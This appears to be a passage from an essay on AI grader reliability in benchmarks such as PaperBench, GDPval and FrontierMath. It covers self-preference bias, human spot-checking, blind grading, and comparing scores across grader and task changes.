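People can grade a random sample of the part that needs judgment. In PaperBench, 400 randomly chosen requirements would take experts at most 100 hours to grade, if they already knew the papers. If the experts and the grader disagreed on 16% of them, evaluators could estimate the grader's average error to within about 4 percentage points and correct the overall score for it. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice, because errors within one submission tend to be correlated.

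The sample should include enough work from each model, especially from the grader's own family, because a grader with high overall accuracy can still be lenient in the way GPT-5 was.

Using graders from several companies reduces self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues found that including accurate graders mattered more than including different model families. Adding a weak model just because another company made it may therefore not help much. They also found that self-preference fell when they removed the criteria on which graders often disagreed. But those criteria may be the ones that need the most judgment, and removing them makes the test narrower, so it would be better to have people grade them. Neither method catches mistakes that every grader on the panel makes, so a panel can't replace the random sample. Including older models might catch a few more of these mistakes, but there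 is little direct evidence of this for grading.

Hiding authors' names removes the effect of the names but not of writing style, as the em dashes in GDPval show. Evaluators can test whether a grader can still recognize authors by asking it to guess who wrote each piece. If it usually guesses right, the grading is not blind even with the names hidden.

Having a grader reason step by step before it gives a verdict is less promising. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that this reduces self-preference, despite earlier claims that it does.

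### Rankings, levels and new graders

The FrontierMath audit illustrates that evaluators can usually be more confident in how models rank than in an absolute score, such as meeting 70% of the requirements. However, the ranking is unreliable if the grader is related to only some of the models, and it may not carry over to different tasks, as the contrast between Epoch's results and GDPx suggests.

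Some decisions still depend on how good a model's work is, rather than on whether it is better than another model's. A company deciding whether to hand a task to a model, for example, needs to know whether the work is good enough. Human grading is worth paying for in such cases, but only until the company has enough grades to decide. If the model fails half of the first 20 pieces of work, the company does not need to grade another thousand.

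Graders also have to change as models improve, which makes it hard to compare scores over time. Evaluators can address this by keeping old outputs and scoring them again with the new grader. Suppose last year's outputs score 40% with the old grader and 46% with the new one. The 6 extra points come from the change of grader. If this year's model scores 60% with the new grader, evaluators should compare that with 46%, not 40%. This works only if the new grader treats both years' outputs alike, so people should grade a few of each to check. PaperBench's set of human grades is useful here because researchers can easily test every new grader on it, though they need to add recent submissions to keep it relevant.

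The tasks may change too. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 can now usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps a test informative but lowers the average score. A model that scores 65% on the remaining tasks may be better than one that scored 65% when the easy task was included.
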